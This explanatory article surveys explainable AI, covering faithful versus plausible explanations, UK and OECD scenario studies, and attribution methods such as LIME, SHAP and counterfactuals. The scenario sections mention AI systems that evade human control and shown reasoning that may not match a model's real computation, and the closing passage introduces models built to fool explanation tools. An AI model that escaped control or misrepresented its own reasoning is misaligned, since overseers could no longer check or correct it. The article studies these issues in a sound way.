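# Explainable or Black Box: Whether Humans Will Understand AI Decisions, and What Depends on It

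## What does it mean to explain a machine's decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the research field that tries to make the decisions of computer systems understandable to the people who use the systems or are affected by them. It deals mostly with black boxes, which are systems whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow, because those workings are secret, too complex, or both. A bank's credit-scoring program and a chatbot can both be black boxes.

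Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a particular person the reasons for a system's decision in a form that person can use. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works, and also the name of the research that pursues this understanding. People use both terms loosely. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) treats them as synonyms but notes that some practitioners reserve "interpretability" for an expert's understanding of the whole model and "explainability" for explaining one decision to an end user.

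In the 1970s, researchers were already working on ways to explain expert systems, programs that applied rules written by people, because the rules had grown too complex for users to follow. Beaudouin and colleagues date the field's revival to 2016, when neural networks needed explaining and the European Union had just adopted a data protection law that some scholars read as granting a right to an explanation.

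### How a trained model reaches a decision

A model of this kind is a long calculation. A program that estimates whether a loan applicant will repay, for example, starts with facts about the applicant expressed as numbers (income, date of birth, a code for the home address), multiplies them by other numbers called weights, and adds up the products. In a neural network, the sums pass through more layers of multiplication and addition, and each layer also applies a simple nonlinear function, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. The final result is a single number, the risk score. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, cuts text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and uses similar arithmetic with a great many weights to calculate a probability for every piece that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation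 again.

The weights come from training. The program begins with more or less arbitrary values, works through the records of past applicants whose repayments the bank already knows, and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough rounds, the scores fit the records fairly well. The developers choose the general form of the model, the training procedure and the data, but not the final weights. They therefore do not wholly determine how the system solves the problem, as the philosopher Zednik (2019) puts it in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. This is a large part of the method's appeal, since training can find patterns that no programmer would have thought of, but it also means that the rule has no author who could explain it.

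According to Zednik, developers usually have access to a network's weights, yet they are often the first to call for further explanation. The effect of one weight depends on many others, and the more abstract features that a network has learned from its data do not map neatly onto single weights.

### What disclosure can cure

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three sources of opacity that people often confuse. The first is secrecy, where the bank, or the firm that sold it the program, keeps the model confidential to protect its business or to stop applicants from gaming the score. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is complexity, where the calculation has so many interacting parts that even a specialist with the full file cannot follow it as a chain of reasons.

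Disclosure ends secrecy, but by itself it does not help an applicant who cannot understand what the bank discloses. She needs someone to explain it to her, or an expert to act for her. Disclosure also does not make a system less complex. If a company published every weight of a language model, that still would not tell anyone why the model gave a particular answer. Udrea, Fuchs and Peissl (2022), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a report from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, similarly distinguish between disclosing code and communicating so that the intended audience understands. They warn that purely technical transparency can even help to obscure who is responsible. Disclosure is still worthwhile, because outside experts cannot begin to work on a system's complexity while the system is secret.

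Complexity is not limited to neural networks. Decision trees and regression formulas are the textbook examples of white boxes, models whose workings anyone with some training can trace. But Samek and Schmid observe in *Nachvollziehbare KI* (2025), a German white paper on explainable AI, that these too are often hard to interpret once they include a larger number of variables.

### One refused loan, several questions

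Suppose a woman applies for a loan, as in Zednik's example. A teller enters her income, date of birth and home address, and a program returns a risk score of 0.794. The back office reads that as high, the bank refuses the loan, and she asks why.

She may want to know which of her facts counted and how much, such as whether her address weighed more than her income. Or she may want to know what would have changed the result, a question that *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) labels "How to be That". The two answers can differ, because the fact that weighed most may be one she cannot alter, such as her date of birth, while a modest change in something that weighed less would have produced a different result.

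She may also be asking how the model works in general, such as what it does with any applicant's income. Beaudouin and colleagues call an account of the whole model global and an account of one decision local. Or she may be asking whether the rule is fair, which no description of the calculation will answer. The bank could show that living in a certain district raised her score without settling whether a bank should count anyone's district against them. A lender can also defend a policy convincingly (people with heavy debts default more often) without showing that debts played any part in this refusal. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Miller (2017) distinguishes such a defence from an explanation by calling it a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it.

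Other people have questions about the same refusal. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not whether it is, and they sort the people around a system into six roles. Zednik adds a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, by which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. The loan program can therefore be clear enough to one employee and opaque to another.

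The teller needs to know only that the date of birth is entered as year, month and day, and which output to pass on. The loan officer in the back office has to know that 0.794 means a relatively high risk, and wants some assurance that acting on it leads to a good decision. The bank's engineer needs the values computed between input and output so that she can correct the program efficiently when it goes wrong. The regulator wants to know whether the program has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. The applicant wants to lower her score or challenge the refusal. Even the earlier borrowers whose records served as training data have a stake. Tomsett and colleagues note that deleting these borrowers' data does not change a neural network's weights until someone retrains it.

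Zednik concludes that the officer, the applicant and the regulator need to know how the score relates to facts about the world, such as incomes and places of birth, and do not need to look inside the black box. This seems too simple for the applicant. If she was refused because the teller typed her date of birth in the wrong order, she can find the mistake only by seeing what went into the program.

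An explanation can also be too detailed for its audience. Beaudouin and colleagues compare the driver of a semi-autonomous car with the engineer who investigates its failures. The driver needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist ahead, so that she can take over. That warning is no use to the engineer, who needs a record of the whole decision process so detailed that it would overwhelm the driver. Sometimes the audiences' interests conflict. An applicant who knows exactly how the score works may be able to lower it without becoming a safer borrower, and Tomsett and colleagues give this as a reason for lenders to be wary of telling her.

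### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can suit its audience and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that much earlier work had mixed together. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. One of their examples is an added program that learns to write explanations from ones people have written. If attached to the loan model, such a program would produce letters that sound like a loan officer's reasons but may have nothing to do with how the model calculated the score.

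The difference matters once someone acts on the letter. If the letter gives low income as the reason but the score depended on the address, the applicant can spend a year raising her income and be refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it, and believes those reasons reflect how the model works. That belief has legal consequences, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

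People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it carefully. Anyone able to check it against the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not prove the explanations faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights words in a text, supposedly the ones a classifier relied on. The program highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept right outputs more often and their performance improves, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier worked. A test of faithfulness has to examine the model itself. One common test is to erase the inputs that the explanation marks as important and see whether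 the output changes.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it leaves something out and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases.

Not all researchers agree that faithfulness must always come first. Miller allows that when the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing explanation could sometimes matter more than the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because persuasion is a goal of the explainer and not a quality of the explanation. The stricter view looks right in the loan case, because the bank gains if the applicant goes away satisfied, while she has to plan her next application around whatever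 reasons the letter gives.

### Why this rather than that

The best guide to how much of the truth an explanation should contain is how people explain things to one another. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on this from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, partly because he thought most researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions.

Miller found that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, usually the one they had expected. He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. People often leave the foil unstated, but it determines what counts as an answer. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but not when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because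 being hot would explain that equally well.

People also rarely expect to hear the complete cause of anything. They select one or two causes from a possibly endless list, and psychologists have studied the biases that affect this choice. The causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, as Miller remarks, but most adults can still tell a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops.

Contrast makes selection easier, because the explainer has to find only what differs between the fact and the foil. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why the program labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, the explainer need only say that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six, and can leave out the eyes and wings.

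The refused applicant might ask why the bank turned her down when it lent to a colleague on the same salary, or why it refused her this year after lending to her last year. Both questions can have short answers. "Why was I refused?" is harder to answer because its foil is just "not refused", and Lipton argued that explaining an event against its mere absence amounts to listing all its causes. A counterfactual explanation provides a definite case for comparison by stating the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. It describes an imaginary applicant who is like her except for, say, a somewhat higher income. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) notes that such a statement is contrastive and selective in Miller's sense, and that it leaves most of the program's workings undisclosed.

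If Miller is right, people affected by a decision seldom want a complete explanation and could hardly use one. Samek and Schmid, writing from the engineering side, similarly argue that a complete explanation of a complex AI system is unrealistic and not always necessary, and that people often fail to explain their own decisions well. But Miller's evidence concerns everyday explanation, and not every question about a machine is of that kind. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers he cites, deny that all why-questions have a foil and hold that some are requests for an unbroken chain of causes. They attribute such questions to curiosity, though an engineer tracing a fault seems to want much the same thing. A regulator who suspects discrimination needs the pattern across thousands of decisions, which the short answer that satisfied one applicant does not contain.

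Choosing which reasons to give also gives the explainer some power. If an applicant's income and address both raised the score, the bank can write that her income was too low and leave out the district. The letter is true but incomplete, and the applicant can't tell that anything is missing. Only someone who understands the model much more fully than she needs to for her own purposes could tell her.

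## Why do studies of AI's future treat explainability as an open question?

A scenario study describes several possible futures, without predicting which will happen, in enough detail for planners to test a policy against each. The scenarios combine different outcomes of critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the future and whose outcome is unknown. Whether people will be able to understand AI systems fits this definition well, since a good deal depends on it and researchers do not know the answer. Yet only some studies include it, and they tend to treat it as part of a broader factor such as safety.

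### How the UK government builds its scenarios

The method is easiest to follow in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The office, which advises the UK government, prepared the scenarios in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. With help from more than 70 experts, it listed 27 smaller uncertainties, including "model interpretability", and grouped them under five headings: capability, access to AI, safety, level of use, and geopolitical context. It then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 under each heading. For capability, these range from systems that improve gradually and respond only when prompted to systems that can set their own goals and act without human input.

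Five headings with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, too many to write up. Using a technique known as morphological analysis, the office compared every outcome with every other and struck out the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts voted for the ones they found most diverse and interesting, and the office turned five of them into full narratives, putting back the detail that the two extremes had left out. It admits that the extremes were an "unrealistically binary simplification", which it needed to reach a manageable number.

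The office attached no probabilities to its scenarios. It also left out any new action by the UK government, so that officials could test policies against them, and it avoided futures that were largely benign. A scenario in which people fail to understand AI is therefore evidence only that the experts thought this could happen.

### Where interpretability comes in

In the 2023 set, interpretability is part of safety. The office asked whether developers can build safe systems and assure "their validity and interpretability". At the safe extreme, people can interpret the models, safety measures keep pace with development, the models follow widely accepted values, and AI runs critical systems only where people are confident in the safeguards. At the unsafe extreme, all of these conditions fail.

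The Government Office for Science treated explainability as an open question because limited interpretability makes it hard to judge whether a system is safe or what new risks it might bring. It thought this had probably also slowed the adoption of AI in fields such as healthcare.

Secrecy appears under a different heading, the level of use. At one extreme, businesses tell the public when their products use AI, and at the other, they keep it opaque. The office cites a survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics in which only 17% of adults said they could often or always recognise when they were using AI. Not knowing that AI is in use is a more basic obstacle than complexity, because a loan applicant who does not know that a program scored her will not think to ask for the reasons behind her score.

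The Government Office for Science rewrote its evidence and narratives for *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026). It added job loss as a sixth heading and renamed safety "security", which now covers alignment (whether systems act as their operators intend), control, interpretability and malicious use. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 under every heading. At the bottom of the security scale, systems often act in unintended ways and evade human control, and nobody can fully explain their reasoning. At the top, systems act as intended and stay under control, and people can understand their reasoning.

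The entry on interpretability, only two paragraphs in an annex, says that some methods for understanding the most advanced models work reasonably well, but it also describes difficulties. Patterns that researchers find inside one model often do not carry over to another, or are too large or fragmented to explain a particular decision. Many systems now display reasoning steps that look easy to follow, but these may not reflect what happens inside the model.

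The office sees some hope that smaller models will make AI easier to understand by 2030. It describes today's leading models as extremely large and optimised to memorise data more than to reason deeply, and suggests that smaller models trained mainly to reason could soon be viable. These would be "more interpretable by design", especially where developers make the reasoning explicit, though they might bring new risks. But the office has also just warned that the steps a model displays may not be the ones that produced its answer. If so, displaying more steps will not by itself make the model easier to understand. A smaller model might still be easier to understand because there is less of it to study.

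The narratives are less definite than the scale. The table shows the scores for capability and security, and what each narrative includes about how well people understand the systems' reasoning.

| Scenario (2026 set) | Capability | Security | People's grasp of the systems' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Not mentioned |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Not mentioned, though open systems allow more thorough evaluation |
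| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Developers can partly verify it |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Developers can partly verify it |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | Too opaque to verify |

Even the highest security score comes with only partial verification. The Government Office for Science scores scenarios relative to the present and to what seems possible by 2030, so a 5 does not mean that the problem is solved. Slow Burn gets a 4 mainly because defences keep up with attackers and malfunctions do little damage, while cuts in investment hold back safety research. Its score therefore does not show whether people will understand AI better in that future.

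### Studies that leave it out

Other scenario studies leave out explainability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It breaks progress down into nine abilities, including language, problem solving and robotic intelligence. The closest of these to explainability is metacognition, roughly a system's ability to monitor its own thinking, but a system could do that well without anyone being able to follow its thinking.

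The choice makes sense for a study of how fast capability will grow. Hobbs and colleagues found the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four futures, so governments have plenty to prepare for even if the futures differ only in speed. *Preparing for the age of AI* (2026), from Germany's appliedAI Institute, similarly sets out three projections that differ only in the speed of progress. Unlike the British office, the institute gives probabilities (5% for a plateau). The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tracks parameters including the availability of computing power and competition between organisations across its scenarios.

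However, a study that varies only capability cannot show how explainability would change the futures it describes. In the future where progress slows, Hobbs and colleagues expect people to review a system's important decisions. Where progress continues, they expect people to set general directions and systems to work with high autonomy within them. Both arrangements would work very differently depending on whether the people in charge can find out why a system did what it did.

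The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in 2024, identifies ten priority risks. The ninth, as listed in *AI's potential futures*, a short OECD article about the report, is "opacity and accountability issues". The article warns that black boxes make harmful behaviour harder to identify and correct. It calls the risk cross-cutting because it can make many of the others worse. Another risk on the list illustrates this. A program that screens job applications may learn to repeat past discrimination in hiring, and the employer will be slower to notice if nobody can tell what the program relies on.

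The OECD treats opacity as a risk to reduce rather than as a critical uncertainty. All ten of the risks it lists exist today and, in its view, need attention now. It recommends that governments fund research on explainability and interpretability and require developers to disclose how they built and tested their models. This advice is reasonable in any future, but it assumes that the research can succeed, and a scenario writer also has to consider what happens if it doesn't.

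### What researchers expect

In a survey that the research group AI Impacts published in January 2024, 912 AI researchers estimated the odds that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Only 20% gave it better than even odds. The question for 2043 was easier to satisfy because it concerned only some systems, but the median answer was still about even.

Most of these researchers were therefore pessimistic about the near future and unsure about the more distant one, which is roughly what a survey would show if the question were open. The 2028 question is demanding because it concerns users, not developers, and true reasons amount to what Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation. A researcher could expect great progress in the study of neural networks and still answer no. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has named 2027 as a target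 for tools that reliably find most problems inside a model, but even if developers had such tools by then, users might still not know the reasons for a model's decisions.

The forecasts are also out of date, because the researchers made them before leading models routinely wrote out a chain of thought before answering. The Government Office for Science counts this change among the main advances since its first set of scenarios. An ordinary user can now read something that looks like a system's reasons. These may not be its true reasons, so the change might have made the researchers more hopeful without giving them good grounds for it.

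Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that understanding of AI systems is falling behind the systems' capability. The warning seems plausible, and it could be true even if interpretability is progressing steadily, because capability could be progressing faster. But nobody can yet plot the two trends on one chart to measure the gap. For capability, the British office can quote figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of the software tasks that leading models complete on their own about half the time. These tasks had grown from a few minutes to 12 hours by February 2026. The office's entry on interpretability has no comparable figure.

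### Several questions in one

AI can be explainable in some uses and a black box in others, so the two are not alternative outcomes of a single factor, of the kind that the scenario method needs at its second step. A court might replace its risk-scoring program with a short points table that anyone can follow, in the same year that a company releases a language model more opaque than any before it. Both of the British sets measure capability by the most advanced general systems. The 2026 set looks at a wider range of models under its other headings, but its entry on interpretability is about frontier models. Explainability in credit scoring and welfare decisions may develop quite differently from what that entry describes.

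Whether an AI system is explainable also depends on who needs the explanation. In the two scenarios from the 2026 set where interpretability has advanced, the people who can check the systems' reasoning are developers. Citizens in those scenarios receive diagnoses and personalised care plans from AI-driven public services, but neither narrative covers whether patients can learn the reasons behind them. Tomsett and colleagues ask to whom a system is interpretable, which the security scale does not measure.

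Understanding also varies in depth. A developer who can detect that a model is pursuing an unintended goal may be unable to explain why it gave a particular customer a particular answer. An applicant may get an exact counterfactual explanation and still learn nothing about how the program works. Placing either case at one end of the scale would be misleading, and giving both a middle score would hide the difference between them.

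The safety scores are even harder to interpret because they combine interpretability with alignment, control and malicious use. The experts who advised on the 2023 set thought that high capability fitted best with less safe systems, because safety measures tend to lag behind. They also paired low capability with less safe systems, because misuse could still grow if there were many weaker systems that were hard to regulate. That second reason doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the models, so a safety score can fall even while understanding improves.

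Explainability is also linked to the other headings, most obviously capability. The Government Office for Science expects more capable systems to be harder to evaluate, and its outlook to 2040 for Transformation Economy warns that rapid improvement could leave people struggling to understand the systems' reasoning. Still, capability alone does not settle the matter, since the office gives quite different security scores to the two scenarios with the lowest capability. The 2026 set has no scenario in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and people can still follow its reasoning. The 2023 set came closer with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. Even in that scenario, one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate across all its uses.

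The office notes that publishing a model's weights makes it easier to research the model's internal workings, but also lets anyone remove its safeguards. Publishing weights could therefore raise one part of the security score and lower another.

Explainability and autonomy affect each other. The office expects that people will give more access and autonomy to systems they consider secure, and if understanding contributes to that confidence, better explanations would lead to more delegation. More delegation then creates more to explain, since a system that works alone for a month makes many choices that nobody watched. But organisations may also delegate without understanding. AI systems are equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and people have nearly the same partial insight into their reasoning. Yet people stay involved in most tasks in the first and drop out of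 most cognitive tasks in the second, where economic pressure to automate is stronger. In Take-Off, people hand over control of critical systems to AI whose reasoning is too opaque to check. Explainability alone does not settle who would then have the authority to decide.

Explainability can still be treated as a critical uncertainty even if it depends on other factors, because morphological analysis handles such dependence by removing combinations that make no sense. The difficulty is that adding explainability to the five headings of 2023 would have raised the number of combinations from 32 to 64, and splitting it into what developers can understand and what affected people can find out would have raised the number to 128.

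Some of these would be easy to remove as incoherent, but fewer than one might think. For example, an applicant can get a useful and accurate explanation from a program that its own developers do not understand. The bank can find a counterfactual explanation by changing one entry on her form at a time and running the program again, without understanding the weights. A language model that has spent a week on a project may have no such short list of entries to change. A scenario that gave both systems the same score would hide this difference.

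## How are the decisions of scoring systems explained?

A scoring system turns a short table of facts about a person or case into a number. Many standard methods for explaining that number change the entries and rerun the system, often thousands of times for one applicant. These explanations are after-the-fact, meaning that a separate method produces them for a model that people cannot understand directly.

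An invented case with only two facts can show how the main methods work. A lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and lends to anyone with at least 35. An average applicant scores 50. One applicant, who has a low income and has missed payments on an earlier loan, scores 10. She would score 40 if she had not missed payments, or 30 if she had missed them but had an ordinary income. Low income alone therefore lowers the score by 10 points and missed payments alone lower it by 20, but together they lower it by 40, which is more than the sum of their separate effects.

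### Fitting a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The method relies on the idea that a model may be very complicated overall and still behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a winding road can be nearly straight.

LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the black box on each copy and notes the scores. It gives more weight to copies that resemble her actual record. Then it looks for a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, that comes as close as possible to the black box's scores on those copies. The quantity it tries to make small is

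Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, f(z) is the black box's score, g(z) is the simple formula's score, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using a complicated formula. The numbers in the winning formula are the explanation.

The invented lender's program can try only four versions of the applicant. If each fact that differs from her record halves a version's weight, the best formula starts at 54.4 and subtracts 16.7 for low income and 26.7 for missed payments. This gives her 11.1, close to her real score of 10. If each difference instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the deductions become 19.1 and 29.1. The explanation therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood someone chooses.

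An approximate explanation can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell whether messages from internet discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages it had not seen. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the collection that would be useless elsewhere, and this could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

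Ribeiro and colleagues also described where LIME fails. If the model is strongly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will describe it faithfully. LIME also cannot report a reason that its chosen features cannot express. It explains image classifiers by hiding patches of the picture, so it cannot explain a program that labels photographs "retro" because of their overall brown tint. The researchers suggest measuring how well the simple formula fits the copies and showing users the result, which would at least warn an applicant when the fit is poor.

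### Dividing up the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a joint gain fairly among the players who produced it. SHAP treats the facts on the applicant's form as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

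The calculation starts from the average score of 50 and adds her facts one at a time. If income comes first, it lowers the score by 10 points, from 50 to 40, and missed payments then lower it by 30, from 40 to 10. If missed payments come first, they lower the score by 20 points, from 50 to 30, and income then lowers it by another 20, from 30 to 10. There is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP averages each fact's effect across the two. Income receives (−10 − 20) / 2 = −15, and missed payments receive (−30 − 20) / 2 = −25. These add up to −40, the full change from 50 to 10.

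For a form with n facts, the value of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of facts other than i, and |S| is the number of facts in the set. v(S) is the expected score when only the facts in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in the expected score when fact i is added to them. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two facts in total.

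Lundberg and Lee adapted results from game theory to show that, once someone has decided how to represent a missing fact, this is the only additive division that meets three conditions. The amounts must add up to the score. A fact missing from the record must receive nothing. If the model changes so that a fact counts for at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, its amount must not fall. LIME with its usual settings can violate these conditions, as in the example above, where it gives the applicant 11.1 points when she has 10. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's procedure return Shapley values. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, works on any model.

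The number of sets doubles with every additional fact. A form with 20 entries has more than a million, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample. Defining "known" in v(S) is a harder problem. Most scoring programs cannot run with blanks on the form, so SHAP has to fill them in, usually with entries from other people. The common shortcut treats the facts as independent, so it can combine a 19-year-old's date of birth with thirty years of credit history.

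The alternative is to borrow entries only from people who share the known facts, which can change the explanation. Suppose the lender's program ignored income, but people with low incomes missed payments more often. If SHAP fills the blanks from all applicants, it attributes none of the decision to income. If it fills them only from applicants with low incomes, a low income lowers the expected score, so SHAP attributes part of the decision to income even though the program never used it. *GRANITE* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the explanations differ only because the facts are related. An engineer looking for the entries that the program uses needs the first explanation, while a regulator who suspects that missed payments stand in for poverty might learn more from the second.

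### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation for the refused applicant depends on the pass mark of 35. With an ordinary income she would score 30 and still be refused. Without the missed payments she would score 40 and be accepted. The explanation is therefore that she would have got the loan if she had not missed payments. It leaves out income, although the Shapley values assign it 15 of the 40 lost points.

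The Shapley values cannot replace this calculation. Adding the 25 points for missed payments back to her score of 10 gives 35, but her real score without them would be 40. Adding back the 15 points for income gives 25, but the real figure is 30. Both sums are too low because SHAP splits the extra damage from the combination between the two facts, while changing either fact removes all of that damage. If the pass mark were 38, a reader of the attribution would wrongly conclude that a clean payment record would not have been enough.

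Moving the pass mark changes the counterfactual but not the attribution. With a pass mark of 45, the applicant would need both an ordinary income and a clean record. If it were 25, either would be enough, so there would be two counterfactual explanations and the lender could choose which to send her.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, examined how such statements could help people understand automated decisions, contest them and get a different result in future. The invented letter would help the applicant with some of this by directing her to her payment record, which she can check for mistakes. But she cannot undo missed payments, so to improve her chances in future applications she can only wait until the record no longer counts.

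The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest one for the applicant. One person could find it easier to reduce her debt by $5,000 and increase her savings by half than to find a job paying $500 more a week, while another would find the job easier. The lender does not know which is easier for a given applicant, and the applicant may find out only by trying. The advice can also become outdated. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) notes that methods of this kind assume a fixed model, so an applicant who spends a year following the letter's advice may find that the lender has since retrained the program.

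These objections apply to using a counterfactual as advice. As a description of what the program would have done, a counterfactual has an advantage over LIME, because anyone with access to the program can enter the changed facts and see whether the decision changes.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one attribution method on the same decision, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and towards approval according to another.

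The researchers then measured how often this happens. They trained various models on four datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants and one of 4,937 defendants with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. They explained the models' predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. For every pair of methods, they compared which inputs ranked as most important, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

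For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven facts to rank, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the facts that the other ranked high. The methods disagreed more on the German loans, which have 20 facts each, and even more on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. They agreed no better on neural networks than on simpler models, and sometimes less. But when LIME and Kernel SHAP explained photographs using the same large patches, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

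Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Those results are from 2022. Research since then has explained much of the disagreement, but the methods still disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of them compute different quantities, so agreement would be surprising. The invented applicant's form illustrates this with only two entries.

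| How the effect is measured | Low income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Add the fact to an average applicant | −10 | −20 |
| Shapley value | −15 | −25 |
| LIME, wider neighbourhood | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| LIME, narrower neighbourhood | −19.1 | −29.1 |
| Remove the fact from her record | −20 | −30 |

Explanations of the same decision can differ and still be correct, because each answers a different question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that analysts first check that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. They should then compare how the methods fill in missing facts and what starting point they use, and check the sampling error against a longer run. They should report a real disagreement only if the methods match on all these points and sampling error does not explain the difference.

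Even a single method can give conflicting explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examined programs that detect floods in satellite radar images. It used methods that hide part of the image and measure how the program's output changes. The attributions changed depending on how the researchers hid the parts.

The advice about matching the methods is sound and should help engineers, who know which quantity they want. It helps the person who receives the letter less, because a lender that would prefer not to mention income can pick the method that makes income look least important and report that method's result accurately.

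*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained models for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy. This makes the explanations more consistent but not more faithful, since two methods can agree and both be misleading. *GRANITE* seems more promising because it looks for groups of cases in which the explanations already agree. A lender could then rely on the attributions for those applicants and be more cautious about the attributions for others. No method can resolve every conflict, because an attribution method provably cannot have all the properties people want from it.

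### Explanations that miss what the model does

Disagreement between explanations alerts people to a problem, but a single explanation that looks sensible and has little to do with the model gives them no warning. The clearest demonstration comes from image classifiers. Engineers explain their decisions with saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered.

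In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing the networks had learned was left. A saliency map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which left no real connection between picture and label to learn, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

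Maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized. Plain gradient maps and ordinary GradCAM changed, as they should. Two further methods gave mixed results. With random weights, the bird in the picture was still visible, but the map's values, counting their plus and minus signs, no longer correlated with the originals. Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. An outline of a bird is a convincing explanation for the label "bird" regardless of how the network reached that label.

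Later work has qualified this verdict but still uses the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. The researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, and even Guided BackProp passed on these. So a method's result on one task, including a failure in 2018, does not prove whether the method is useful on others. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, runs the randomisation test on the classifier's maps and reports that they change substantially.

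Someone can also deliberately make an explanation method produce misleading results. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built programs that decided cases purely by race or sex, and disguised them so that the explanations would not reveal this. They tested the programs on data about 6,172 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,994 American communities with crime statistics, and 1,000 German loan applicants.

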